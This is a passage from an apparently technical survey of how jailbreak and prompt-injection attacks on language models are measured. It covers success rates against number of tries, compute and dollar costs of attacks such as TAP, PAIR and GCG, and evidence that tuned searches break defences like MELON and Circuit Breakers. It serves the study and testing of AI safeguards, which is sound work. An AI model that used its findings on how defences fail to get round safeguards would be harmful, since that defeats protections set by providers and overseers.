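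The choice of judge shifts all of these curves. Granite labelled 4.4% of the replies as unsafe, while the HarmBench judge labelled only 0.3% of the same replies as unsafe. With Granite as the judge, the attack on Qwen2.5 3B succeeded on all 400 requests at a budget of roughly 100 tries. With the HarmBench judge, the fitted curve suggests this would take about 20,000 tries.

### When each try depends on the replies

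All of these laws assume that one try has no influence on the next. *Escaping Alignment* states outright that its model does not describe iterative attacks such as PAIR. In a tree search, the chance of success can change from call to call. Let *h* be the chance that call *b* succeeds on a request, given everything the search has seen in the failed calls before it. The chance of success within *B* calls is then

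$$1-\prod_{b=1}^{B}\bigl(1-h_b\bigr).$$

If *h* never changes, this is the earlier formula. If instead the first call has a 2% chance of success and useful replies add 2 percentage points with every call, up to 20% at the tenth, the search succeeds within ten calls 69% of the time, compared with 18% for ten independent tries at 2% each. If the same search gets stuck after three calls and its chance per call drops to zero, it succeeds about 12% of the time, and more calls will not raise that.

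Both directions are plausible for TAP, because partial answers can guide the search, while pruning and identical refusals can leave it stuck. Several prompts in each round are revisions of the same parent and may share its weakness, so three failures in that group provide less information than three failures from separate tries. He and colleagues suggest that very uniform refusals from the GPT-OSS models made AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that chooses its strategies according to the target's replies, less effective. Uniform refusals could also explain TAP's poor results on those models, though nobody has tested that explanation for TAP.

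If a measured success rate exceeds the ceiling for independent tries, the chance of success per call must have risen, though a rate below the ceiling doesn't rule out a rise. On JailbreakBench, PAIR succeeded on 0.8% of requests with one call and 29.8% within five. Independent tries would have allowed at most 4% within five calls, so PAIR's chance per call rose. The target model's replies may have helped, or the attacker model's opening prompt may be much worse than its later ones. Running PAIR with the replies hidden from the attacker model would distinguish these explanations.

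Other results that look like evidence of learning fall below the ceiling for independent tries. *AutoAdv* (2025) presents a conversational attack that succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with five, and attributes the improvement to feedback from earlier replies. Five independent tries at 35% could succeed up to 88% of the time, so the rise alone does not prove that feedback helped. It probably did, because tries without feedback would come that close to 88% only if all the requests were about equally hard, which is unusual.

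A result below the ceiling is harder to interpret. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) includes TAP as a baseline against Claude Haiku 5.5, a small current model from Anthropic. TAP succeeded on 15% of AdvBench requests within 10 calls and 25% within 40. If each further 10 calls had also succeeded on 15% of the remaining requests, the rate at 40 would have been 48%. Either the remaining requests were harder or the later calls were less effective, and these two rates are not enough to tell which.

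### Comparing the chance per call

The next table converts the JailbreakBench averages into the chance that a call succeeds when all earlier calls on the same request have failed, averaged over each stretch of the budget.

| Calls | Best-of-N | TAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 16.4% | 0.8% |
| 2–5 | 5.4% | 6.6% | 8.3% |
| 6–10 | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| 11–30 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 31–50 | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
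| 51–100 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

With independent tries, this figure can only fall, because the attack breaks the easy requests first and leaves the harder ones. Best-of-N's figure falls steadily, as expected. TAP's falls faster, from almost twice best-of-N's to about half of it.

Part of TAP's decline must also come from having solved the easy requests early, but that does not explain all of it. At 30 calls both attacks had succeeded on 59.6% of requests, so they had equally many left. Over the next 20 calls, best-of-N gained 9.2 points and TAP gained 5.8. TAP's remaining requests may have been harder for TAP in particular, or its later calls may have been poorer tries.

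Alternatively, some TAP searches may have ended before using 100 calls. In a repeat of the experiment with Mistral 7B as the attacker model, TAP failed on 29 of the 100 requests against GPT-4o. If each failure had counted as 100 calls, the failures alone would have added 29 calls to the average, but the published average is 18.1. Unless that figure is a mistake, some searches stopped early, perhaps because the topic check had deleted every prompt. If a curve flattens because the attack has stopped making calls, it doesn't measure the target's resistance to further calls.

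PAIR's weak finish is likely because He and colleagues ran it as one chain of up to 100 rounds instead of the many short chains that Chao and colleagues used. Restarting might have kept its chance of success per call higher.

The search in *ContextualJailbreak* sometimes succeeded more often per attempt as it went on. On GPT-OSS 120B, the chance of reaching a score of 5 was about 0.7% per attempt between 10 and 50 attempts, and 1.3% between 50 and 100. It also rose on Llama 3.1 70B, but fell on the other two targets. Independent tries could produce a rise only by luck, which is hard to exclude here because the figures for GPT-OSS 120B rest on nine successes in the first stretch and 13 in the second. The same judge also steered the search and graded the results, so some of the late successes may be judging errors.

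### Can a small test predict a tree search?

In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran measured four kinds of attack, including a reply-driven one in which the attacker model refines its own prompts. They counted effort in computation instead of calls, and fitted a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off at a ceiling. They report that attacks that rewrite prompts were more efficient than those that use numerical optimisation.

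A saturating curve and a power law can look alike over the measured range but predict different success rates beyond it. A saturating curve allows for requests that the attack will never break, while under a power law success keeps rising towards 100%. TAP's success rate on Claude Haiku 5.5 was 15% at 10 calls and 25% at 40. A power law through those two points would reach about 38% at TAP's original maximum of 340 calls. If the search had stalled at 40 calls, the rate would stay at 25%, and if it had started to make use of the replies, the rate could exceed 38%.

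Attacks also differ in how much they gain from a larger budget. When Zhang and colleagues restricted budgets that had originally allowed up to 50 interactions, the success rates of Crescendo and FITD, which both escalate gradually, changed less than those of some other attacks. CKA-Agent achieved most of its successes in the first of its five iterations. A growth rate measured for one attack therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another.

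Even when a defence lowers the attack success rate, the rate may still rise with more tries. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* found that, on classification tasks, attack success rose smoothly with the computation spent on the attack, both for undefended models and for models trained to resist attacks.

The laws for independent tries can still apply to a tree search if each try is a whole search. Suppose an evaluator runs TAP several times on each request, with fixed settings and nothing carried over between runs. The searches are then independent, and *p* is the chance that a complete search succeeds. The evaluator can count the successful searches on each request, fit a distribution as SABER does, and predict the result of 10 or 100 restarts. This forecast would apply to an attacker who keeps restarting, but not to one who keeps growing a single tree. It also requires several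 full searches per request, whereas most published TAP results come from one.

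## In what unit should the attacker's budget be counted?

The budget curves in the last section count target calls, but many attacks have limits set in iterations, turns or nodes. These units mean different things in different attacks, so two searches with the same stated limit can make very different numbers of calls.

### Converting iterations into target calls

In TAP, an iteration is one round of the whole tree. With the original settings, a full round makes at most 40 calls to the target. In CKA-Agent, the tree search by Wei and colleagues, an iteration is one trip down the tree. Each trip asks up to three questions at each of up to five levels, for a maximum of 15 calls. In PAIR, an iteration is one prompt in one chain.

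| Attack | One iteration | Most target calls in one iteration | Most target calls in ten iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, original settings | A round of the whole tree | 40 | 340 |
| CKA-Agent | A trip down the tree | 15 | 150 |
| PAIR, one chain | One prompt | 1 | 10 |

TAP's total is 340, not 400, because its first two rounds are smaller. PAIR's total depends on how many chains run in parallel. Chao and colleagues ran 30 chains per request, so each round made up to 30 calls.

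The number of calls per iteration can also differ between implementations of the same attack. The version of TAP that He and colleagues ran makes at most 30 calls an iteration, while the default settings in Microsoft's PyRIT allow about six.

Turns have the same problem, because an attack may retry a turn several times. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit turns and target calls separately. Their stricter setting allows five turns and ten calls. Crescendo may retry each turn three times in that setting, so the turn limit alone would have allowed 20 calls. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) describes a tree search with a similar problem. The search limits the number of nodes it evaluates, but it makes additional model calls that this limit does not cover.

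Conversions like these give only an upper limit on the number of calls. TAP used less than a tenth of its limit against GPT-4, so an evaluator who wants the actual number has to log the calls.

### The case for target calls

He and colleagues give three reasons for making target calls the main unit. Every black-box attack must call the target, but only some use an attacker model or a search judge. Providers limit access to their models, and repeated harmful requests can lead to warnings or a suspended account. Finally, anyone running a test can count the calls, even when the target is a commercial model of unknown size.

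Counting only target calls leaves out the work an attack does between them, so He and colleagues list attacker-model calls separately. The next table shows how many calls of each kind four attacks needed to reach two success rates on Llama 3.1 8B, using the JailbreakBench requests. The target-call figures are the smallest budget per request that reached the success rate, and the attacker-call figures are averages over all requests at that budget.

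| Attack | Target-call budget for 60% | Mean attacker calls | Target-call budget for 90% | Mean attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | not reached | – |

ReNeLLM looks extremely efficient when only target calls are counted, because it may rewrite a prompt many times before sending it. To reach 60% success, PAIR needed a larger target-call budget than ReNeLLM but less than half as many attacker calls. Which attack is more efficient depends on whether the attacker is short of access to the target or of computing power.

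The gap between target calls and attacker calls can also be large for TAP on newer targets. With a budget of 20 target calls, TAP succeeded on 50% of requests against GPT-5 and made an average of 45 attacker calls per request. Its total number of model calls was higher still, because the attacker-call count excludes calls to the judge and to any model that checks prompts before they are sent, such as the one TAP uses for its topic check.

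Target calls also vary in size. He and colleagues let ordinary targets write up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) and reasoning models up to 3,072. Later calls in a conversation process more text than early ones because each includes the earlier turns. He and colleagues acknowledge that their unit ignores token use, prices and the labour of writing templates by hand, and their method does not yet cover conversations.

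### The case for computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue for measuring the attacker's budget in computation. They borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, where engineers rate a system by the effort needed to break it. On this view, a defence does not have to be perfect if breaking it takes more computation than realistic attackers can use.

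Their unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step. One pass of *L* tokens through a model with *N* parameters takes about 2*NL* FLOPs. A step of PAIR uses three models, so its cost is

$$c_{\text{PAIR}} \approx 2N_T L_T + 2N_J L_J + 2N_A L_A,$$

where *T* is the target, *J* the judge and *A* the attacker model. A template attack has no attacker model and drops the last term.

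The third attack they tested, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses much more compute per step. This white-box attack adds a short string to the request and uses the target's gradients to improve that string. Each step runs 128 candidate strings through the target, computes one set of gradients and then generates one response. A GCG step therefore counts as one target call if only responses are counted, the same as a step of PAIR.

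To draw a risk-compute curve, Ehghaghi and colleagues run each attack with limits from one step to ten. At each limit λ, they plot the success rate against the average computation spent per request:

$$\text{average spend at limit } \lambda \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{\lambda} \bigl(1-R(t-1)\bigr)\,c(t).$$

Here *c*(*t*) is the average compute used in step *t*, and *R*(*t* − 1) is the share of requests on which the attack succeeded before that step. Those requests use no more compute, because the attack stops at its first success. The "compute to 50% risk" is the average compute used at the smallest step limit at which the attack succeeds on at least half the requests. If the attack never reaches 50%, the reported value is infinite. This result is censored, since the attack might have reached 50% with an eleventh step.

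These results are for the final version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 200 HarmBench requests. A TFLOP is a trillion FLOPs.

| Attack | Success within ten steps | Compute to 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54% | 503.6 TFLOPs |
| PAIR | 79% | 72.4 TFLOPs |
| JailBroken (random choice of fixed templates) | 90% | 25.7 TFLOPs |

All three attacks had the same limit of ten steps, yet GCG needed about 20 times as much computation as the templates to succeed on half the requests. Ranking the attacks by success rate would put them in the same order here, but would not show how much they differ in the computation they need.

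Tulu 3 was trained in stages, and the later stages reduced the compute needed to attack it. After the first stage, training on example answers, the template attack needed 52.4 TFLOPs to reach 50%. That fell to 40.9 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 25.7 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The success rate also shows that the model became easier to attack, rising from 50% to 67% and then 90%.

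Some of the argument for counting computation supports budget curves in any unit. Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine one model that is jailbroken on the first attempt and another that resists nine attempts and is jailbroken on the tenth. The attack success rate at ten steps is 100% for both, but a curve based on target calls would also distinguish them. Counting computation adds information when attacks use different amounts of it per step, or when the attacker works without querying the target.

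Their transfer test is an example of the second case. They developed GCG strings on Qwen2.5 0.5B and used them against the larger Qwen3 8B, where the strings succeeded on 15% of requests. The attacker runs the compute-heavy search on its own hardware, so counting target calls leaves out nearly all of the effort. The provider's access limits would not have slowed that search either.

The totals also depend on the evaluator's choice of judge. The smallest target used at most about 0.3 TFLOPs per response, so most of the 8.2 TFLOPs that the template attack needed against it must have gone to the 8-billion-parameter judge. A larger judge would have made the same target appear to need more compute to break.

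The paper's stated input lengths also don't fit its compute totals. At the stated length of around 2,000 tokens, one judge call would take 32 TFLOPs, more than some of the totals for whole attacks. The totals make sense if the lengths are in characters, because 2,000 characters is about 500 tokens and a judge call would then take about 8 TFLOPs.

### Does a larger target only look stronger?

A larger model uses more computation for every response, whether or not it is better at refusing. Suppose an attack on each of two models succeeds on the fifth call for every request, with responses of the same length, and one model has ten times as many parameters. The larger model uses ten times as much computation, but the attacker needs five calls for either target.

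Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, so we can check how much this matters. Each cell gives the compute needed to reach 50% risk, with the success rate within ten steps in brackets.

| Target | GCG | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 TFLOPs (99%) | 8.2 TFLOPs (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 TFLOPs (81%) | 13.4 TFLOPs (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 TFLOPs (73%) | 22.8 TFLOPs (94%) |

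The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, and GCG used 20 times as much computation against it. If the target had done all the computation, size alone would explain most of the increase. The judge's computation does not grow with the target's size, so size explains less than that, but the published totals do not separate the judge's computation from the target's.

GCG's success rate fell from 99% to 73% with the same number of steps, so the larger model did resist it better. The templates' success rate fell by only five percentage points, although their cost almost tripled. Cost alone would therefore overstate how much protection the extra size gave.

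The objection is therefore sound, but it applies only to comparisons between targets of different sizes. It does not affect the comparison of three attacks on one Tulu model, or of the models from Tulu's training stages, which all have 8 billion parameters. The problem is worse for commercial models, because outsiders usually don't know their size and so can't calculate the computation.

Computation is a good unit for comparing attacks on the same open model. For testing a defence on a commercial service, target calls are the better main unit, because the tester can count them exactly and the provider can limit them. Attackers who use such a service pay for tokens instead of running the target themselves.

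### Money

The AI safety organisation FAR.AI measures attacks in dollars. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) estimates what an attacker would expect to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on at least 75% of the requests in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons. Finding a jailbreak that can be reused is a different goal from that of TAP, which starts a new search for every request.

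Their attacker has a pool of candidates, each a combination of known techniques, and works through them in random order:

1. It tries a candidate on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half.
2. It tests each survivor on enough further requests to bring the total to 103, and stops at the first one that passes as universal.

The expected cost is

$$\text{cost} = \bar{c}\,\bigl[K_1+\bar{s}\,(K-K_1)\bigr]\cdot\frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}\cdot r.$$

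An attempt uses an average of *c̄* of the attacker's budget, and *s̄* is the average chance of passing the first test. The two sample sizes are *K*₁ = 8 and *K* = 103. The pool contains |*V*| candidates, and *w* is a candidate's chance of passing both tests. The factor *r* increases the budget needed when the successful candidates are near-copies, because there are fewer distinct ideas for the attacker to find.

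Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt costs 2 cents and a tenth of the candidates pass the first test. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate. If the weights of 1,000 candidates add up to 20, the attacker expects to try 50 of them. With *r* = 2, the cost is $0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $35.

The table gives the published estimates for two of the four models tested in July 2026. For the other two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is more than $14.2k in every field.

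| Field | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | $307 | $102 |
| Biological weapons | more than $14.2k | more than $14.2k |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | $393 | $136 |
| Explosives | $316 | $164 |
| Cyberattacks | $581 | $206 |

The estimates given only as more than $14.2k are censored because no candidate turned out to be universal. The bound comes from a statistical rule of thumb that if none of 1,000 random candidates works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would. At a rate of 3 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no successes is about 5%. This upper limit on the share of working candidates gives a minimum expected cost of finding one.

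The same $14.2k appears for all four models, so it reflects the size of the test and cannot be used to rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol. It also applies only to this pool of candidates. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that search against a live target because these were too expensive to run at that scale, though they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The bound therefore doesn't measure the cost of a tree search, which can find an answer to one request cheaply even where a reusable jailbreak is expensive. Franco's small TAP searches, for example, succeeded on 5.0% of a different set of requests against Fable 5.

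The finite estimates depend heavily on how the attacker spends its money. Without the cheap first test, the estimated cost for chemical weapons rises from $102 to $719 on Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $3,300 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models stayed in the same order when Timm and colleagues varied these settings, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

A budget in money can combine expenses that other units keep apart, such as long and short responses or calls to different models. But prices change for commercial reasons. If a provider halves the price of its model, the cost of breaking the model also halves, even though the defence is the same. The leaderboard's estimates also exclude the cost of building FAR.AI's tools, because they assume the attacker already has them.

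### Hours of expert work

Human testers often measure their effort in hours. For example, the title of a 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, includes the phrase "thousands of hours of red teaming". The number of model calls would be a poor measure of such work, because a person may spend a day studying a defence and then send only a few prompts.

The leaderboard shows how much a person's skill can matter. One experienced red-teamer put together 500 candidates by hand from the same techniques as the 1,000 random ones. Against Grok 4.5, 385 of the handmade candidates (77%) were universal in at least one field, compared with 63 of the random ones (6%). Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and 2%.

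The dollar estimates cover only the random search, and Timm and colleagues do not report how long the expert worked. If the expert had worked 40 hours at $100 an hour, the labour would have cost $4,000, many times the price of the calls in the table. But the expert's experience made each call far more productive, so a budget that lists only calls or only hours would be misleading.

An hour is not a standard amount of effort either. A specialist with automated tools can do more in an hour than a beginner typing prompts, and a hundred people working ten hours each may not find what one person would find in a thousand hours. Hours are most informative when the evaluator also reports how many people took part, what experience and tools they had, and how many calls they made.

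### Single-number summaries

Some researchers combine success and effort in one figure. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, divide the average budget spent per request by the success rate, which gives the cost per successful jailbreak:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{\bar{b}}{\mathrm{ASR}}.$$

They then divide the result for a defended model by the result for the same model without the defence. Their defence, TRACE, trains a model to reason about the whole conversation before each reply. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the cost per success by a factor of 3.1 to 122, depending on the attack.

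The highest figure, 122 for an attack called ICON, rests on very little data. ICON succeeded on 104 of 120 requests (86.7%) without the defence and on two (1.7%) with it. The drop in success rate accounts for a factor of 52, so the attacker made only about 2.3 times as many attempts per request with the defence. One more success against the defended model would have lowered the figure to about 81, and one fewer would have raised it to about 244.

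The budget's unit also differs between attacks. Miah and colleagues count turns for two attacks, separate attempts for two others, iterations for another two and reformulations for ICON. The division removes the unit, but a tenfold increase in turns may not add the same amount of work as a tenfold increase in iterations.

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, take a different approach and give less credit to late successes, since every extra call is another chance for the provider to notice the attack. Each failure scores 0, and each success scores

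$$1 - 0.2\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2,$$

where *K* is the number of steps after the first and *N* is the most allowed. The average over all requests is the cost-aware success rate. Even a success on the last step keeps 80% of its value, so the penalty is mild.

In Menon and Cheng's experiments, the discount adds no information about PAIR. PAIR's success rates on three models were 17%, 31% and 60%, and the discounted rates were 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%, each exactly 80% of the original. The formula gives this result if every success receives the full penalty, and Menon and Cheng report that PAIR always used its whole budget of 20 iterations. They suggest that PAIR's discount is larger because each iteration uses more resources, but the formula doesn't account for resources used per iteration.

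The penalty also depends on each attack's step limit. Menon and Cheng allowed GCG 250 steps and PAIR 20. A success after about 20 steps therefore loses 20% of its value for PAIR and about 0.1% for GCG, so the discounted scores do not compare the two attacks at equal effort.

An invented example shows what both summaries leave out. An attack makes up to 13 calls on each of 100 requests. Against target P, it succeeds on 52 requests at the first call and fails on the rest. Against Q, it succeeds on all 100, but only at the thirteenth call. Against R, it succeeds on 80 at the first call and fails on the rest.

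| Target | ASR@1 | ASR@13 | Mean calls per request | Calls per success | Cost-aware success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 52% | 52% | 6.76 | **13** | 52% |
| Q | 0% | 100% | 13 | **13** | **80%** |
| R | 80% | 80% | 3.4 | 4.25 | **80%** |

P and Q look equally strong when measured by calls per success, but which one is stronger depends on the attacker's budget. With one call per request, an attacker succeeds on half the requests against P and none against Q. With 13 calls, the attacker succeeds on every request against Q but still only half against P. Q and R look equal when measured by the cost-aware rate, although no request succeeds against Q in the first 12 calls and most succeed against R immediately.

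The number of calls per success also depends on the limit the evaluator chooses. If the limit for P rose from 13 to 100 calls, the attack would succeed on the same 52 requests, but the extra calls on the other 48 would raise the calls per success from 13 to 93. P would appear to take seven times as many calls to break, even though neither the target nor what the attacker obtains had changed.

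## What does a success rate at a fixed budget show about a defence?

Suppose an attack on a model has a 5% chance of success on each call, and a defence cuts this to 0.5%. Assume also that all requests are equally hard and the calls are independent. With 20 calls per request, the attack succeeds on 64% of requests without the defence and on 9.5% with it. To succeed on 90% of requests, it needs about 45 calls per request without the defence and about 460 with it. The attacker needs about ten times as many calls, but can still succeed on any request given enough of them.

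A very different defence could give almost the same result at 20 calls, such as one that makes 85% of requests impossible to jailbreak and has no effect on the other 15%.

| Calls per request | No defence | Delay: 0.5% per call on every request | Lasting protection for 85% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.75% |
| 20 | 64% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% | 15% |
| 460 | 100% | 90% | 15% |

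These two defences look the same in a test with 20 calls, but an attacker with 460 calls succeeds six times as often against the first as against the second. Also measuring the success rate at 100 calls would show the difference.

The delaying defence also seems to help less as the budget grows. It cuts the success rate by a factor of ten at one call, almost seven at 20 calls and only 1.1 at 460. The claim that it "cuts attack success by 85%" is true at 20 calls but wrong at most other budgets.

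With real targets, even the ranking of models can depend on the budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the open model Qwen3 4B with a version that had received extra safety training. When PAIR used little computation, the safety-trained version was easier to break than the original. With more computation, it was harder to break, and within ten steps PAIR succeeded on 75% of requests against it and 98% against the original. An evaluator who stopped early would have concluded that the training had made the model easier to break. The result also depended on the attack, as the safety training raised the success rate of the gradient-based attack GCG from 36% to 67%.

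### Searches that stop at the limit

When success rates are low, nearly all searches reach their limit without succeeding, so their results are censored. In the TAP runs reported in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, between 91% and 95% of searches against each Anthropic model ended without a confirmed success. Each search was allowed three rounds, and most successes came early. Franco concludes from this that further iterations would gain an attacker little, but the runs cannot show what a tenth round would have added.

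Medical statisticians have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and their methods carry over. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, treat the number of attempts before the first jailbreak as a survival time. They estimate the share of requests broken within *s* attempts with the Kaplan–Meier formula:

$$\hat D(s) = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{s}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

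Here *n* is the number of searches still running at attempt *j*, and *d* is the number that succeed at that attempt. If every unsuccessful search runs to the same limit, the formula gives the ordinary success rate. It is useful when some unsuccessful searches stop before that limit.

Suppose an evaluator attacks ten requests and succeeds on two of them at the first attempt. Four of the other searches then stop because the evaluator's credit runs out. Of the four that continue, one succeeds at the second attempt. The plain success rate counts the interrupted searches as failures, so it is 3 out of 10, or 30%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 1 − (8/10 × 3/4) = 40%, because it leaves the interrupted searches out of the calculation for the second attempt.

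This correction assumes that the interrupted searches would have done as well as the others. That assumption is reasonable if credit runs out at random, but doubtful when a TAP search ends because the topic check has deleted every prompt, since that may happen more often on difficult requests.

Talokar and colleagues used the method on STING, their attack on AI agents that can use tools. STING tries up to ten strategies for each request, with up to ten turns per strategy. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 71% of searches ended at the limit without success. A separate score for how much of the harmful task the agent carried out was still rising, from an average of 28.0 out of 100 after five strategies to 32.3 after ten.

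They also add up the estimated success rates after each of the ten strategies. If an attack breaks half the requests with the first strategy and no more later, the sum is 5. If it breaks the same half only with the tenth, the sum is 0.5. The sum therefore distinguishes targets that have the same final success rate but take different numbers of strategies to break. It doesn't show how a target would hold up against an eleventh strategy.

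Some searches stop too soon because the search judge wrongly reports a success. Franco's PAIR attack on Opus 4.8 ran eight chains of up to 12 rounds, or at most 96 target calls, and stopped at the first reported success. Across 4,346 searches, the panel upheld 333 reported successes, or 15.5% of those reported. This implies that about 1,800 searches, or 42%, stopped at a false success. Some of them might have found a real one with their remaining calls. The panel also saw only the replies the search judge had flagged, so it could not recover any successes the judge had missed. For this reason Franco calls the published rates lower bounds.

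### Attacks tuned to the defence

A success rate can also understate a defence's weakness because the attack was a poor match for it. Nasr and colleagues, for example, broke twelve defences with attacks tuned to them, mostly at success rates above 90%.

The defences were of four types: instructions added to the model's prompt, training on known attacks, a separate filter, and a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of fixed attacks, but a tuned search reached 96%. Against Circuit Breakers, a training method that targets jailbreaks, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning reached 100%. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand, so judging errors do not explain these results.

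The next table gives some of their prompt injection results, on tasks where an AI agent handles things like email and travel bookings. The fixed attack is a single published template. The search could make up to 800 queries per task.

| Model | Defence | Fixed attack | Search | Median queries, successful searches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
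| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | none | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | none | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MELON | 23% | 95% | 13 |

Spotlighting marks trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it, and PIGuard is a filter. The fixed attack template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who tested any of these defences on GPT-5 Mini with that template would have measured a 0% attack success rate and learned nothing about the defence.

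The medians leave out failed searches, so they can understate a defence's effect. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, fewer than half of the searches succeeded, so the median over all tasks is more than 800 queries, even though the median for successful searches rises only from 58 to 73.5. On the same model, MELON barely lowers the success rate at 800 queries, from 75% to 71%, but the successful searches took almost twice as many queries. The success rate at 800 queries would not show most of that delay.

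### More budget or a better attack?

The step from a fixed template to a tuned search changes several things at once. The search gets many more tries and reads the replies. In some tests it also saw a filter's confidence score, and it could be given a description of the defence. Adding the fixed template to the earlier MELON comparison, which used Llama 3.3 70B, allows a partial separation:

| Attack on MELON | Success rate |
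|---|---|
| Fixed template | 23% |
| Search, with no information about MELON | 76% |
| Search, with full knowledge of MELON | 95% |

Knowing the defence's design added 19 percentage points to the success rate. The other 53 came from replacing the template with a search, which has a larger budget and also uses the target's replies. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed, and the comparison covers one defence on one model.

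Nasr and colleagues provide some evidence about the effect of budget alone. Their searches usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so the remaining 600 or more added little. They expect several independent searches per task to do better, because results varied a lot between runs, but they did not test this.

The level at which the curve flattened depended on the search as much as on the defences. The search levelled off at 69% of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both it and the human competitors attempted, while the humans collectively succeeded on all 29. Part of the humans' advantage was their number, since up to about 500 people tried each combination. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%, and two others did worse than the search. But an evaluator who saw only the search's curve flatten at 69% might have concluded that the remaining 31% were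 safe.

Budget and design can also work together, because extra tries can give an attacker time to learn how to beat the defence. In the attack on a defence called Data Sentinel, the attacker model first proposed simple prompts, which all failed and got uniformly low scores. Midway through its training, it found a few that partly worked and refined these into a prompt that exploited details of the defence. If the budget had run out during the first phase, the measured success rate would have been close to zero.

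### What zero successes can rule out

An evaluation in which every attack fails still leaves some uncertainty. Let *p* be the share of all similar requests on which the attack would succeed. The chance that it fails on *n* requests chosen at random is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

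The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. FAR.AI also used this rule of three to estimate minimum costs. Zero successes in 50 requests, for example, rule out a success rate above about 6%.

The limit applies only to the attack and budget in the test. Suppose an attack makes 20 calls on each of 50 requests and always fails. The true success rate at 20 calls could still be almost 6%. If all requests are equally hard and the calls are independent, each call would then have a 0.3% chance of success, and an attacker with 1,000 calls per request would succeed on 95% of requests.

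Counting the 1,000 failed calls instead of the 50 requests does not give a stronger result. The limit falls from 6% to 0.3%, but it then applies to the chance of success per call rather than per request. The calculation also requires the calls to be independent, which they are not in a tree search.

Changing the attack can matter even more. Nasr and colleagues used 80 tasks, and the fixed template succeeded on none of them against GPT-5 Mini, which gives an upper limit of just under 4% on its success rate. That limit applies only to the template, and the search succeeded on 75% of tasks against the same model. The limit also assumes that the requests are a random sample of those that matter. Researchers assemble most test sets by hand, so the limit does not extend to kinds of request they left out.

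### How judging errors add up

A measured success rate can also be too high, because a judge's false alarms add up over many calls. If the final judge wrongly marks a random 1% of harmless replies as harmful, a target that never gives a harmful answer will seem to fail on about 63% of requests after 100 calls per request.

To keep this false success rate below 1% at 100 calls, the judge must make fewer than one such mistake per 10,000 harmless replies. By the rule of three above, confirming that would require checking about 30,000 harmless replies by hand and finding no errors by the judge. Missed successes are usually less serious at large budgets, because the judge can still catch a later success if the attack works again.

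The errors also distort comparisons between targets. If a judge accepts a share *t* of harmful replies and a share *f* of harmless ones, the chance that it accepts a reply is

$$p\,t+(1-p)\,f.$$

In the opening example, a judge that accepts 97% of harmful replies and 1% of harmless ones would overstate the success rate both with and without the delaying defence. At 20 calls, the measured rate is 70% rather than the true 64% without the defence, and 26% rather than 9.5% with it. The rate with the defence almost triples because nearly all the defended target's replies are harmless, and the judge can wrongly accept any of them. Such errors therefore make good defences look worse than they are.

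*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with the majority view of three people on 596 responses. The HarmBench classifier flagged 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of all the responses it flagged were harmful. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones.

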